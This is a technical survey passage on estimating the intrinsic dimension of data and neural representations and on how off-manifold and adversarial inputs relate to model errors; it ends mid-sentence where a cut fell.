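# Intrinsic dimension estimates and what they predict about model behaviour off the training distribution

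## What intrinsic dimension is and what it means to leave the data manifold

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It is usually far smaller than the number of values needed to record each item. A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but almost every choice of those numbers produces something like television static, and the choices that look like photographs form a thin, highly organised subset. The idea is old in statistics and in the study of chaotic systems. Machine-learning researchers have adopted it partly because it may help explain why neural networks fail. A network learns from examples that vary in few directions, so training may leave its behaviour in the remaining directions more or less to chance, and this may be why small or strange changes to an input can make it err.

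That explanation combines three claims: that data are low-dimensional, that existing procedures measure the dimension correctly, and that the resulting number predicts how a model fails. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

### One object, one angle

Grillet and Souto (2022), in *Effective Estimation of the Dimension of a Manifold from Random Samples*, give a simple example using 200 greyscale pictures of a 3D computer model, a monkey's head called Suzanne, at random angles. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, so its 4,096 brightness values are the coordinates of a single point in a 4,096-dimensional space. In the simplest of their three sets, only one angle changes from picture to picture, and knowing that angle is enough to redraw the picture exactly. As the head turns full circle, the point travels along a closed loop in that space.

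The ambient dimension, D, is the number of coordinates, here 4,096. The intrinsic dimension, d, is 1. The difference D − d is the dimension gap, or codimension. It is the number of directions in which the data do not vary, here 4,095. If a second angle can also vary, the pictures form a surface and d = 2. If a third can vary, d = 3, and the gap has only fallen to 4,093. The same is true of images generally. As long as d is small, D − d is close to D whatever the exact value of d.

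The loop is curved, so the midpoint between two points on it lies off the loop. That midpoint is the pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures of the head, which looks like a double exposure rather than the head at an intermediate angle.

In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) built richer families of this kind. Their version of dSprites, a set of drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts, varies size, orientation and the two coordinates of position, so d = 4. Their version of COIL-20, a set of photographs of twenty objects, varies the horizontal viewing angle, the scale and the rotation of the image, so d = 3. D is 4,096 in both. Such families are useful because somebody chose the factors of variation, so we have a full list of them, which nobody has for ordinary photographs.

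### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, the way a curve looks like a line and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that high-dimensional data from the real world mostly lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) give examples including images of three-dimensional objects under changing light and camera position, and the phonemes of speech. They attribute the low dimension to physical constraints. When a head turns or a lamp moves, for example, the pixels do not change independently. They also note that standard methods such as principal component analysis, which look for flat structure, work badly when the data lie near a curved set like the loop above.

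Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write that the validity of the manifold hypothesis is still debated, though many researchers credit it with part of deep learning's success. These researchers reason that the number of examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with dimension, so a learner can need far fewer examples if the effective dimension is, say, 20 rather than 3,072. Some researchers replace the single manifold with a union of several, perhaps one for each class of image.

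The same terms apply inside a network. Each layer represents an input as a vector of activations, and the ambient dimension is the number of entries in that vector. Schulte and Rügamer report that it rose from about 1,500 in version 2 of DINO, a family of image models, to 4,096 in version 3. For text, these representations are the natural place to study geometry, because a prompt is a string of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel can be brightened by one per cent. A language model turns each token into a vector, and researchers who estimate dimension often use the vector at the last position, which carries information about the whole prompt.

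"Intrinsic dimension" can also describe a model's parameters rather than its data. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li and colleagues (2018) restricted a network's parameters to a randomly chosen subspace during training and looked for the smallest subspace in which the network still learned its task nearly as well as usual. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. A low intrinsic dimension in this sense means that few adjustable quantities are enough to train or adapt the model. It does not measure the dimension of the data or of the representations.

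### Dimension at a point

To get from the picture of a loop to a definition that works for any distribution, one can ask how much data lies close to a given point. Let μ be the probability distribution of the data, x a point, and B(x, r) the ball of radius r around x. The pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer trace to Young (1982), is

d(x) = lim (as r → 0) of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

Intrinsic dimension at a point x measures how fast the probability inside a small ball around x grows with the ball's radius r. On a smooth curve, the ball contains a stretch of length about 2r, so the probability is proportional to r. On a surface, it contains a disc of area about πr², so the probability is proportional to r². On a d-dimensional manifold, the probability is roughly c·rᵈ, where c depends on how dense the data are near x. Taking logarithms gives log c + d·log r, and dividing by log r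 gives d + log c / log r. The second term vanishes as r shrinks, which leaves d regardless of the density. Halving the radius therefore halves the probability when d = 1, quarters it when d = 2, and divides it by 1,024 when d = 10.

The definition applies to one point at a time, so the dimension it gives, called the local intrinsic dimension, can vary from place to place. *On consistent estimation of dimension values* (2024) stresses that local dimension gives information about regions of the data cloud that a single global number misses. There are also several global definitions, but Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that the standard ones all agree on a smooth manifold, so the choice among them matters less than it might seem.

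Noise is a bigger difficulty. If a distribution has a density on the whole of an N-dimensional space, its pointwise dimension is N at every point of its support (*On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension*, 2013). A camera that adds independent noise to every pixel produces such a distribution, so the formula gives 4,096 for noisy pictures of the turning head, however faint the noise. The dimension still appears to be 1 only at radii well above the noise, where the probability grows with radius as it does along a curve. The noise also moves the picture further than the error in a single pixel suggests. Independent errors combine as the square root of their number, so a random error of size σ in each of 4,096 pixels moves the picture by about 64σ.

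### Why a finite dataset has no dimension of its own

The formula describes a distribution, but a researcher only ever has a sample. Applied to the sample itself, the formula gives every finite dataset a dimension of zero, which is useless. Once the ball around one of the 200 pictures is small enough, it contains only that picture. As the ball shrinks further, its share of the data stays at 1/200 while log r falls without limit, so the ratio goes to zero.

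Binnie and colleagues point out that a curve, which has dimension one, can pass through every point of any dataset. At the other extreme, 200 points always lie in some flat space of at most 199 dimensions. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the support of the underlying distribution, the region where its probability lies, can have an intrinsic dimension, and that a dataset cannot.

Ruling out the curve that passes through every data point requires limiting how sharply a manifold may bend and how closely it may double back. The usual measure of both is the reach, the largest distance such that every point nearer than that to the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Hairpin bends lower the reach, as do strands that pass near each other without touching. Grillet and Souto explain that without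 a lower bound on the reach, a one-dimensional curve could be so tangled that it looked like a manifold of higher dimension. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) imposes a similar bound to exclude manifolds with unlimited curvature or near self-intersections. Such a bound is an assumption about the source of the data that the sample alone cannot confirm.

The estimate also depends on scale, the range of distances over which it is made. Grillet and Souto's pictures show how much scale can matter even without noise. Their method counts the pairs of pictures that are closer together than each of two distances, then calculates a dimension from the growth in the count. For the 200 pictures with one free angle, the estimate was 1.13 using the 30 closest pairs, 1.59 using 122, 1.64 using 249 and 1.45 using 516, which round to 1, 2, 2 and 1. The estimates for the set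 with two free angles were much better, at 2.02 to 2.08, while those for the set with three ranged from 3.33 to 3.54. Two hundred pictures is a small sample, but the true dimension was known here, as it is not for most real data.

### Off the manifold or out of distribution

At any picture of the turning head there is one direction that stays on the loop, which is to turn the head slightly. The other 4,095 lead away from it. An off-manifold input is one that has moved in those other directions, in which the training data do not vary. An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlikely under the training distribution, whether or not it lies on the manifold. For a classifier that has learned from ordinary road photographs, the combinations look like this:

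| | Likely under the training distribution | Unlikely under the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **On the data manifold** | A school bus, upright, from the front | The same bus lying on its roof |
| **Off the data manifold** | The upright bus with a trace of ordinary camera noise | The upright bus plus a faint pattern computed to fool the classifier; pure static |

The lower-left cell is nearly empty because anything clearly off the manifold is also out of distribution. If the data lay exactly on the manifold, every point off it would have probability zero. Real photographs lie only near it, so a displacement no larger than the camera's noise is still typical. Out-of-distribution points can still lie on the manifold, as the overturned bus does.

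Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested that case in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They placed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects before a virtual camera and varied six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, so the images of any one object formed a family of at most six dimensions. Inception-v3, an image classifier, recognised about 83% of familiar views, but its median accuracy per object was 3.09% over random poses. Some of those poses put the object far from the camera, so rotation does not account for the whole drop, but a turn of 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause an error. The classifier also misclassified photographs of real vehicles in odd positions.

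Six years later, most models still had trouble with unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to choose between two labels for a rotated object. The best of five pure image classifiers was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude and GPT-4 models, which handle both images and text, also did significantly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Google's Gemini was the exception, with its 1.5 Flash version reaching 97.7% on rotated objects, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited time.

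Papers use these terms loosely. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, draw much the same distinction for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They argue that photographs from other collections lie on the manifold of natural images but are out of distribution for that classifier, while a small artificial distortion probably takes an image off the manifold. They nonetheless call adversarial inputs a special type of out-of-distribution input, which is correct but hides the difference. Whether an input is off the manifold also depends on which manifold an author means. A photograph of a class absent from CIFAR-10 lies on the manifold of all natural images, but arguably not on the manifold of CIFAR-10.

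Much of the dispute over why models fail is about whether the errors lie off the manifold or along it, in regions that the training data cover thinly. The dimension gap could explain errors off the manifold, but it explains little about errors along it, which are more likely to come from missing examples.

### Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model makes a mistake but a person sees no relevant difference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines it as a modified sample that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses.

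Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when the strongest attack tried can change each input by no more than a fixed amount. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the full brightness range for each pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that earlier ones missed.

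Adversarial examples are harder to place in one row of the table than the usual account suggests. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) treats ordinary adversarial examples as off the manifold, and reports that on-manifold examples exist but were significantly harder to obtain. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) compared the two kinds directly by projecting the change after each step of the attack either onto a local flat approximation of the manifold or away from it. Off-manifold changes were smaller and looked like low-level noise around the object. On-manifold changes were larger and visibly meaningful. For example, to get a plane classified as a bird, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. If such changes go far enough, the picture does show something more like a bird, and classifying it as one is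 no longer clearly an error.

By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, and concluded that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the size of the change an attack needs and how often attacks succeed are different measures. Also, the true manifold of photographs is unknown, so the experiments used an approximation, and an attack that strays slightly from the true manifold would still count as on-manifold.

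A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its safety training should have prevented. It need not be a small change to another prompt. Some jailbreaks are fluent requests in ordinary prose and others end in strings of apparent gibberish, so we have no reason to expect them all to fall in the same cell of the table.

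## How dimension is estimated from samples and from generative models

The pointwise dimension is a limit as the radius shrinks to zero, which a finite sample cannot reach. Every estimator therefore works at some positive radius and assumes something about how the data lie within it, usually that their density is roughly constant. Older estimators use the distances and angles between sample points. Newer ones use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new examples resembling its training data, and measure how the learned distribution changes when blurred with noise.

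### Distances to the k nearest neighbours

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) from the way points fill a small ball. Let Tⱼ be the distance from a data point x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The derivation assumes that the density is roughly constant in the ball around x that reaches the k-th neighbour. On a d-dimensional manifold, the region within distance t of x takes up a fraction (t/Tₖ)ᵈ of the ball's volume, so each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours lies within t with probability (t/Tₖ)ᵈ. The higher the dimension, the closer the neighbours tend to be to the edge of the ball.

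Logarithms turn this crowding into an estimate. For any one of the nearer neighbours, at distance T, the probability that ln(Tₖ/T) exceeds a value s is e^(−ds). That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the average of the logarithms estimates 1/d, and inverting it gives

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, where the sum runs over j = 1, …, k − 1.

Levina and Bickel derived the same formula by maximum likelihood. They modelled the number of points within each distance of x as a Poisson process, the standard model for points scattered independently at a constant rate. The likelihood also depends on the unknown density near x, but the density cancels, so the estimate needs only distances.

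Suppose the four nearest neighbours of a point lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms of 1.0/0.5, 1.0/0.7 and 1.0/0.9 are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.105, which add up to 1.155. Their average is 0.385, and the estimated dimension is 1/0.385, or 2.6. Levina and Bickel note that dividing the sum by k − 2 instead of k − 1, where k is the number of neighbours, removes the bias in large samples. Here that lowers the estimate to 1.7, and such a large change suggests that four neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate. With the k − 2 version, the variance of the estimate at one point is about d²/(k − 3), where d is the true dimension, so for k = 4 the standard deviation is about as large as d itself. For k = 20 it is still about a quarter of d.

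Increasing the number of neighbours, k, reduces this noise but enlarges the ball, so the manifold bends more and the density varies more within it. In Levina and Bickel's simulations with a five-dimensional Gaussian, the estimate was much too high for the smallest values of k, close to 5 by k = 10, and too low for large k, though less so in larger samples. They chose to average the estimates over k = 10 to 20 and over all the points in the dataset.

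The way local estimates are averaged over points matters, especially when k is small. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean. MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out that if the points are treated as independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is highest at the harmonic mean, which is the inverse of the average inverse. Local estimates of 2 and 6 have an ordinary mean of 4 and a harmonic mean of 3. The harmonic mean is better because each point gives a good estimate of 1/d, and inverting noisy estimates before averaging them inflates the result. With the k − 1 formula, the expected local estimate is d·(k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 6% too high for k = 20 but twice the true value for k = 3. Pooling the logarithms before inverting, as the harmonic mean does, almost removes this error. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists both means as ways to get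 a single figure, so "the MLE" at small k may refer to different quantities in different papers.

### TwoNN: the ratio of two distances

The fewer neighbours an estimator uses, the smaller the region in which the density has to be constant. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses the fewest neighbours possible, two. It computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for each point, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to its first and second neighbours, and uses these ratios to estimate one dimension for the whole dataset.

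The distribution of μ follows from the same picture of a ball. Hold the second neighbour fixed at distance r₂. The first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius, so the probability that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is t^(−d). That is the same event as μ > t, and therefore

P(μ > t) = t^(−d) for t ≥ 1.

Facco and colleagues derived this result from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. If the density is constant, these volumes are independent random draws whose typical size depends on the density, so the density cancels when one volume is divided by another. The density only has to be constant around each point out to its second neighbour, so it can vary across the dataset.

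Since ln μ again has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, the maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

This is the MLE with k = 2 and harmonic averaging. For four points with ratios 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05, the logarithms are 0.405, 0.182, 0.095 and 0.049. They add up to 0.732, so the estimated dimension is 4/0.732, or about 5.5.

Facco and colleagues themselves estimated d by fitting a line. If F(μ) is the share of ratios no larger than μ, the formula above implies that −ln(1 − F(μ)) = d·ln μ. They sorted the ratios, plotted the left side against ln μ, and took the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They discarded the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points can change the slope. In a 20-dimensional test set with many outlying points, the slope was 6.05 with every point and 22.16 after trimming. For a uniform 14-dimensional cube,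 trimming changed the slope only from 14.09 to 13.91.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, showed that replacing N with N − 1 makes the maximum-likelihood version unbiased. For the four ratios above, that gives 4.1. The line fit gives 7.4 without the largest ratio, which has to be left out because its F is 1 and the logarithm is infinite. With so few points the three versions disagree widely, but they converge as the sample grows. The standard deviation of the unbiased version is about d/√N, or 3% of d with 1,000 points. This assumes that the ratios are independent, which is not quite true because nearby points share neighbours.

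Setting P(μ > t) to one half shows that the median ratio is 2^(1/d). *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) inverts this relation to get a quick form of TwoNN, which estimates d as ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first when d = 2, 3.5% further when d = 20 and only 0.7% further when d = 100. Telling 100 dimensions from 110 therefore requires distinguishing a median of 1.0070 from one of 1.0063, and small departures from constant density can easily shift the median by more than that. Denti and colleagues advise reading TwoNN estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds.

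Estimators of this kind don't account for the space around the data. Binnie and colleagues point out that these estimators can therefore return a dimension higher than the number of coordinates, which is impossible for a real manifold.

### Gride: the same ratio at larger distances

Because TwoNN uses each point's two nearest neighbours, it also works at the smallest distances in the dataset, where noise matters most. Denti and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions. One random number fixes the position of each point, so the true dimension is 1, but after they added a little noise to each coordinate, TwoNN gave 2.99. The estimate was a fair description of the data at that distance, because the noise fills three dimensions.

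Thinning the data can reduce the effect of noise on the estimate. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat surface and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With all the points, neighbours were so close together that the noise raised the estimate. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were further apart and the estimate was 2. They recommend plotting the estimate against subset size and looking for a plateau, where it hardly changes. With very small subsets, the estimate drifts towards 1 because any two points lie on a line.

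Gride, the Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator of Denti and colleagues, reaches larger distances without throwing data away. It replaces r₂/r₁ with the ratio of the distances to two more distant neighbours, in practice usually the 2k-th and the k-th. With k = 1, it is TwoNN. Writing μ for the new ratio and B for the beta function, a standard normalising constant, the density of μ is

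f(μ) = d·(μᵈ − 1)^(k−1) / ( B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1) ).

No formula gives the best d directly, so software searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. μᵈ is the volume of the ball that reaches the 2k-th neighbour divided by the volume of the ball that reaches the k-th. Its median is exactly 2 for every k, so the median of μ is 2^(1/d), as in TwoNN. The spread around that median narrows as k rises. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the likelihoods for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10 and finds that they overlap less as k rises from 1 to 16 to 256. It also takes a confidence interval from how sharply the likelihood peaks.

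Gride assumes that the density is constant out to the 2k-th neighbour, which is less likely to hold as k grows. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a trade-off in which distant neighbours make the estimate more robust to noise, but the density is more even among close ones. It proposes choosing a different neighbourhood size for each point. A simpler method is to compute Gride at many values of k and report a value from a plateau. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects k this way separately for each model and training checkpoint. A plateau is some evidence that the estimate is reliable, though data with structure at several distances can have more than one plateau.

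### Counting pairs

The correlation dimension comes from the study of chaotic systems. It does without the idea of a k-th neighbour and counts how many pairs of points are closer together than r:

C(r) = 2/(n(n − 1)) × (number of pairs with |xᵢ − xⱼ| < r).

On a d-dimensional manifold C(r) grows as rᵈ for small r, so the slope of log C(r) against log r is an estimate of d. With only two radii, the estimate is

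d̂ = [log C(r₂) − log C(r₁)] / [log r₂ − log r₁].

If doubling the radius raises the number of pairs within it from 100 to 800, the estimated dimension is log 8 / log 2 = 3. Grillet and Souto used this kind of calculation for their estimates for the turning monkey's head.

The difficulty is choosing the radii. Levina and Bickel applied the method to 481 video frames of a rotating hand and found two straight stretches in the plot. The stretch at the smallest distances, which they would normally have used, gave a dimension of 19.7, and the other gave 3.9. They rejected the first as clearly unreasonable, which they could do only because they already knew roughly what the answer should be.

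Pair counts also give more weight to crowded regions, since a cluster with twice as many points contributes about four times as many pairs. If only the shape of the manifold matters, Binnie and colleagues suggest using the packing number, which is the largest number of points that can be kept with no two closer than r. For a d-dimensional manifold, it grows as r^(−d) as r shrinks, and adding more points to the same region barely affects it.

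### Principal components and the participation ratio

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix of a set of points. These are the variances of the data along perpendicular axes, the first of which is the direction of greatest variance. Local PCA applies this to the neighbours of one point and estimates the dimension as the number of large eigenvalues. A small piece of a d-dimensional manifold is almost flat, so d eigenvalues should be large and the rest close to zero.

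For an exactly flat manifold without noise, the remaining eigenvalues are zero. Curvature makes them positive, but only slightly if the neighbourhood is small. For example, if an arc of a circle extends a tenth of the radius to either side of its midpoint, the variance across the arc is about 1/1,500 of the variance along it, so local PCA easily identifies the arc as one-dimensional. Local PCA also needs enough neighbours, because ten points span at most nine dimensions.

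On real data the eigenvalues usually shrink gradually, and the user has to decide which are large. Binnie and colleagues review several rules. Suppose a neighbourhood has eigenvalues 4.0, 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Rule | Threshold in this example | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Keep eigenvalues above the mean | 1.6 | 2 |
| Keep enough to explain 90% of the variance | 7.2 of 8.0 | 3 |
| Keep eigenvalues above 5% of the largest | 0.2 | 4 |

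Other rules compare the eigenvalues with those of random data. One shuffles each coordinate separately among the neighbours, which keeps the variance of every coordinate but removes the relations between coordinates. It then counts the original eigenvalues that exceed those of the shuffled data.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

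PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If m eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, PR = m. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, PR falls between 1 and the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The five in the table give 64/25.46, or about 2.5. Researchers usually compute PR from the covariance of the whole dataset, which makes it a linear measure. It then shows roughly how many perpendicular axes share the variance, which can differ from the number of directions in which the data can vary at a given point.

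A circle varies equally along two axes, so its participation ratio (PR) is 2, but its intrinsic dimension is 1. This gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, the closed curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 10t and sin 10t has 20 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, so its PR is 20. Its intrinsic dimension is still 1 because the single number t determines every point, and TwoNN would give about 1 on a large enough sample.

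The participation ratio can also underestimate the intrinsic dimension. Levina and Bickel generated five-dimensional Gaussian data in which every pair of coordinates had the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the cloud is longer in one direction than in the others, with eigenvalues of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the participation ratio falls to 2.5. The MLE stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1, because the data still vary in five directions. For the same reason, multiplying one coordinate by 100 changes the participation ratio but not the intrinsic dimension.

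Even careful authors confuse intrinsic dimension with linear dimension. The hand in Levina and Bickel's video rotated along a one-dimensional path, but the MLE gave 3.1. They called this reasonable because it takes several basis images, such as front, back and profile, to represent all the poses. But the number of basis images needed is a measure of linear dimension. If only the pose changes from frame to frame, the frames lie on a curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1 however many basis images it takes to represent them.

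### Angles and trees

Angles between a point's neighbours can be used to estimate dimension because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. On a line, two neighbours of a point lie in either the same direction or opposite directions, while in 100 dimensions the angle between them is almost always close to 90 degrees. DANCo computes a maximum-likelihood dimension from distances, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the angles between each point's neighbours, and averages each of the distribution's two parameters over all points. It then computes the same quantities for artificial samples of the same size from spheres of every candidate dimension, and picks the dimension that matches best. This should correct for errors from having too few points. However, Levina and Bickel had already criticised an earlier calibration method because the bias depends on how the data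 are distributed, and real data may be distributed very differently from uniform samples on a sphere.

Expected simplex skewness (ESS) also estimates dimension from the neighbours of a point. In its simplest form, it draws lines from the neighbours' centre to two neighbours at a time and divides the area of the resulting triangle by the area it would have if the lines met at a right angle. This ratio is the sine of the angle between the lines. For points that fill a ball evenly, the average sine is 0 in one dimension, 0.64 in two, 0.79 in three and 0.95 in ten. ESS averages the observed sines, giving more weight to longer lines, and interpolates between these values to estimate the dimension. Versions that use more than two neighbours at a time replace areas with volumes.

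Another family of estimators measures how the length of a network connecting the points grows with the sample size. One such network is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In d dimensions, the typical spacing of n points is proportional to n^(−1/d), and the tree has n − 1 links, so its total length grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d). On a surface, quadrupling the number of points roughly doubles the tree's length. The estimator builds trees on subsets of different sizes, finds the slope m of log length against log n, and returns 1/(1 − m). Persistent homology, which tracks the shape of data across distances, leads to the same calculation. In its simplest form, it records the distances at which clusters of points merge as the allowed gap widens, and these distances are the lengths of the tree's links. The estimate becomes fragile in high dimensions,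 as Binnie and colleagues explain, because the slope is then so close to 1. Increasing the slope from 0.95 to 0.96 raises the estimate from 20 dimensions to 25.

### Blurring the data with noise

Generative models make it possible to estimate the dimension at a point without searching for its neighbours. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes three such methods. The oldest, LIDL, shows the principle most clearly.

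Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the data. The noise turns a thin manifold into a fuzzy slab, and the blurred data have an ordinary density p_σ(x) at every point of the D-dimensional space. For a point x on the manifold, that density is roughly the amount of data within about σ of x divided by the volume over which the noise spreads it. The amount of data grows as σᵈ and the volume as σᴰ, so p_σ(x) is proportional to σ^(d−D), and

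log p_σ(x) ≈ (d − D)·log σ + constant.

The slope of log density against log noise is therefore d − D, the negative of the dimension gap. In three-dimensional space, halving the noise doubles the density at a point on a surface (d − D = −1) and quadruples it at a point on a curve (d − D = −2). If the data fill the whole space, the density hardly changes.

To use this, LIDL gets the density of the blurred data from normalizing flows, which are generative models that can calculate the density at any point. It trains a separate flow at each of several noise levels, evaluates log p_σ(x) with each flow, and fits a line to the results. The estimate is D plus the slope. One drawback is that this requires training several models. Another is that the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers. For the pictures of the turning head, D = 4,096 and the slope should be −4,095, so a 1% error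 in the slope moves the estimate by 41 when the true dimension is 1.

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To do this, it learns the score, s(x) = ∇ log p_σ(x), at every noise level σ. The score is a vector with D entries that points in the direction in which the blurred density p_σ rises fastest.

Close to the manifold, the score points almost straight back towards it, because the density falls steeply across the manifold and changes slowly along it. The normal-bundle method, proposed by Stanczuk and colleagues, counts the independent directions in which scores point. It adds a little noise to x many times, computes the score at each noisy copy and stacks the scores as columns of a matrix. With enough columns, the scores span all D − d directions perpendicular to the manifold. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent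 directions among its columns, is then D − d, and subtracting it from D gives d. For a curve in three-dimensional space, the scores lie in a plane, so the rank is 2 and d = 1.

In practice no direction is completely absent from the scores, so the method has to count singular values (the matrix's strengths in different directions) above a threshold, and it has the same main weakness as local PCA. It is also slow. Stanczuk and colleagues recommend 4D noisy copies, so one estimate for the pictures of the head requires 16,384 scores. When Kamkari and colleagues tried to apply the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, computing the scores for one image took 2.5 hours, and they would still have had to find the rank.

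### FLIPD: reading the slope from one model

Kamkari and colleagues' own method, FLIPD, computes LIDL's slope from a single diffusion model and without fitting a line. Blurring with Gaussian noise obeys the heat equation, the same law that describes how warmth spreads through a solid: ∂p_σ/∂σ = σ·∇²p_σ, where ∇² adds up the second derivatives in all D directions. Dividing by p_σ and multiplying by σ turns the left side into the slope of log p_σ against log σ. On the right, ∇²p_σ/p_σ equals tr ∇s + |s|², where ∇s is the matrix of derivatives of the score and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The slope is d − D for small σ, so

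d ≈ D + σ²·(tr ∇s + |s|²).

The formula is easy to check on a flat manifold. The blurred density is a Gaussian of width σ in each of the D − d directions perpendicular to the manifold, so the score changes at a rate of −1/σ² in each of them. The score hardly changes along the manifold and is close to zero on it. The trace is then −(D − d)/σ², and the formula gives D − (D − d) = d. This formula applies to models that only add noise. Many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, and Kamkari and colleagues give a rescaled version for these.

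Calculating the trace exactly takes about D evaluations of the network's derivatives, but a few random vectors are enough to approximate it. With one such vector, FLIPD took about 0.2 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion, using the model's internal encoding of 16,384 numbers instead of the 786,432 pixel values. Kamkari and colleagues argue that the encoding should preserve the dimension, but leave testing this to later work.

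The user still has to choose the noise level σ. The formula becomes exact only as σ goes to zero, where the scores of trained networks are numerically unstable. Kamkari and colleagues plotted the estimate against σ and looked for a knee, a bend after which the curve levels off. In one test, the data lay partly on the surface of a doughnut and partly on a circle running through the middle of its tube. For points on the surface, the curve had a knee at 2, the correct dimension, and another at 1 when the noise was larger, because enough noise blurs the doughnut into a one-dimensional ring.

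On images, the estimates depend on the network's architecture. With a simple fully connected network, a knee-finding program gave average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 170 for FMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Such networks could not produce good samples of more complex images, so Kamkari and colleagues switched to UNets, the convolutional networks common in image generators. With UNets the program no longer gave sensible estimates, and they set the noise level by hand. They call the dependence on architecture surprising and list it as a limitation. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants the number itself, because a dataset's dimension can't depend on which network someone trained on it.

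The ranking of images was more reliable. With UNets, the rank correlation between FLIPD estimates and PNG file size was 0.82 to 0.88 across four datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.44 for ESS. Images with more detail and texture got higher estimates. But file size measures complexity, and an image can be complex without having many directions in which it can vary. The correlations suggest that FLIPD measures a consistent property of images, but they don't show that this property is dimension.

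### How quickly FLIPD converges

Kamkari and colleagues proved that their formula has the right limit on flat manifolds, and Leung and colleagues later extended the proof to curved ones. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, studied how fast the formula approaches that limit. They separate two errors. The first comes from using a positive σ and, on a smooth manifold with a smooth density, is at most proportional to σ². The second comes from having only n data points. For the hardest distributions in the class they consider, the best possible estimator of the FLIPD value at a given σ has a mean squared error proportional to 1/(nσᵈ).

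The quantity nσᵈ is roughly the number of data points within σ of x, and it falls faster as σ shrinks when d is larger. Halving σ while keeping the second error the same takes four times as much data when d = 2 and 1,024 times as much when d = 10. The number of coordinates D affects only the constants, so the rate is no worse for larger images if d stays the same. The lower bound on the error applies to any procedure that learns only from the n data points, including training a neural network.

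Seo and colleagues also worked out what FLIPD computes when the score is exactly that of the blurred sample. The answer is a weighted average of squared distances:

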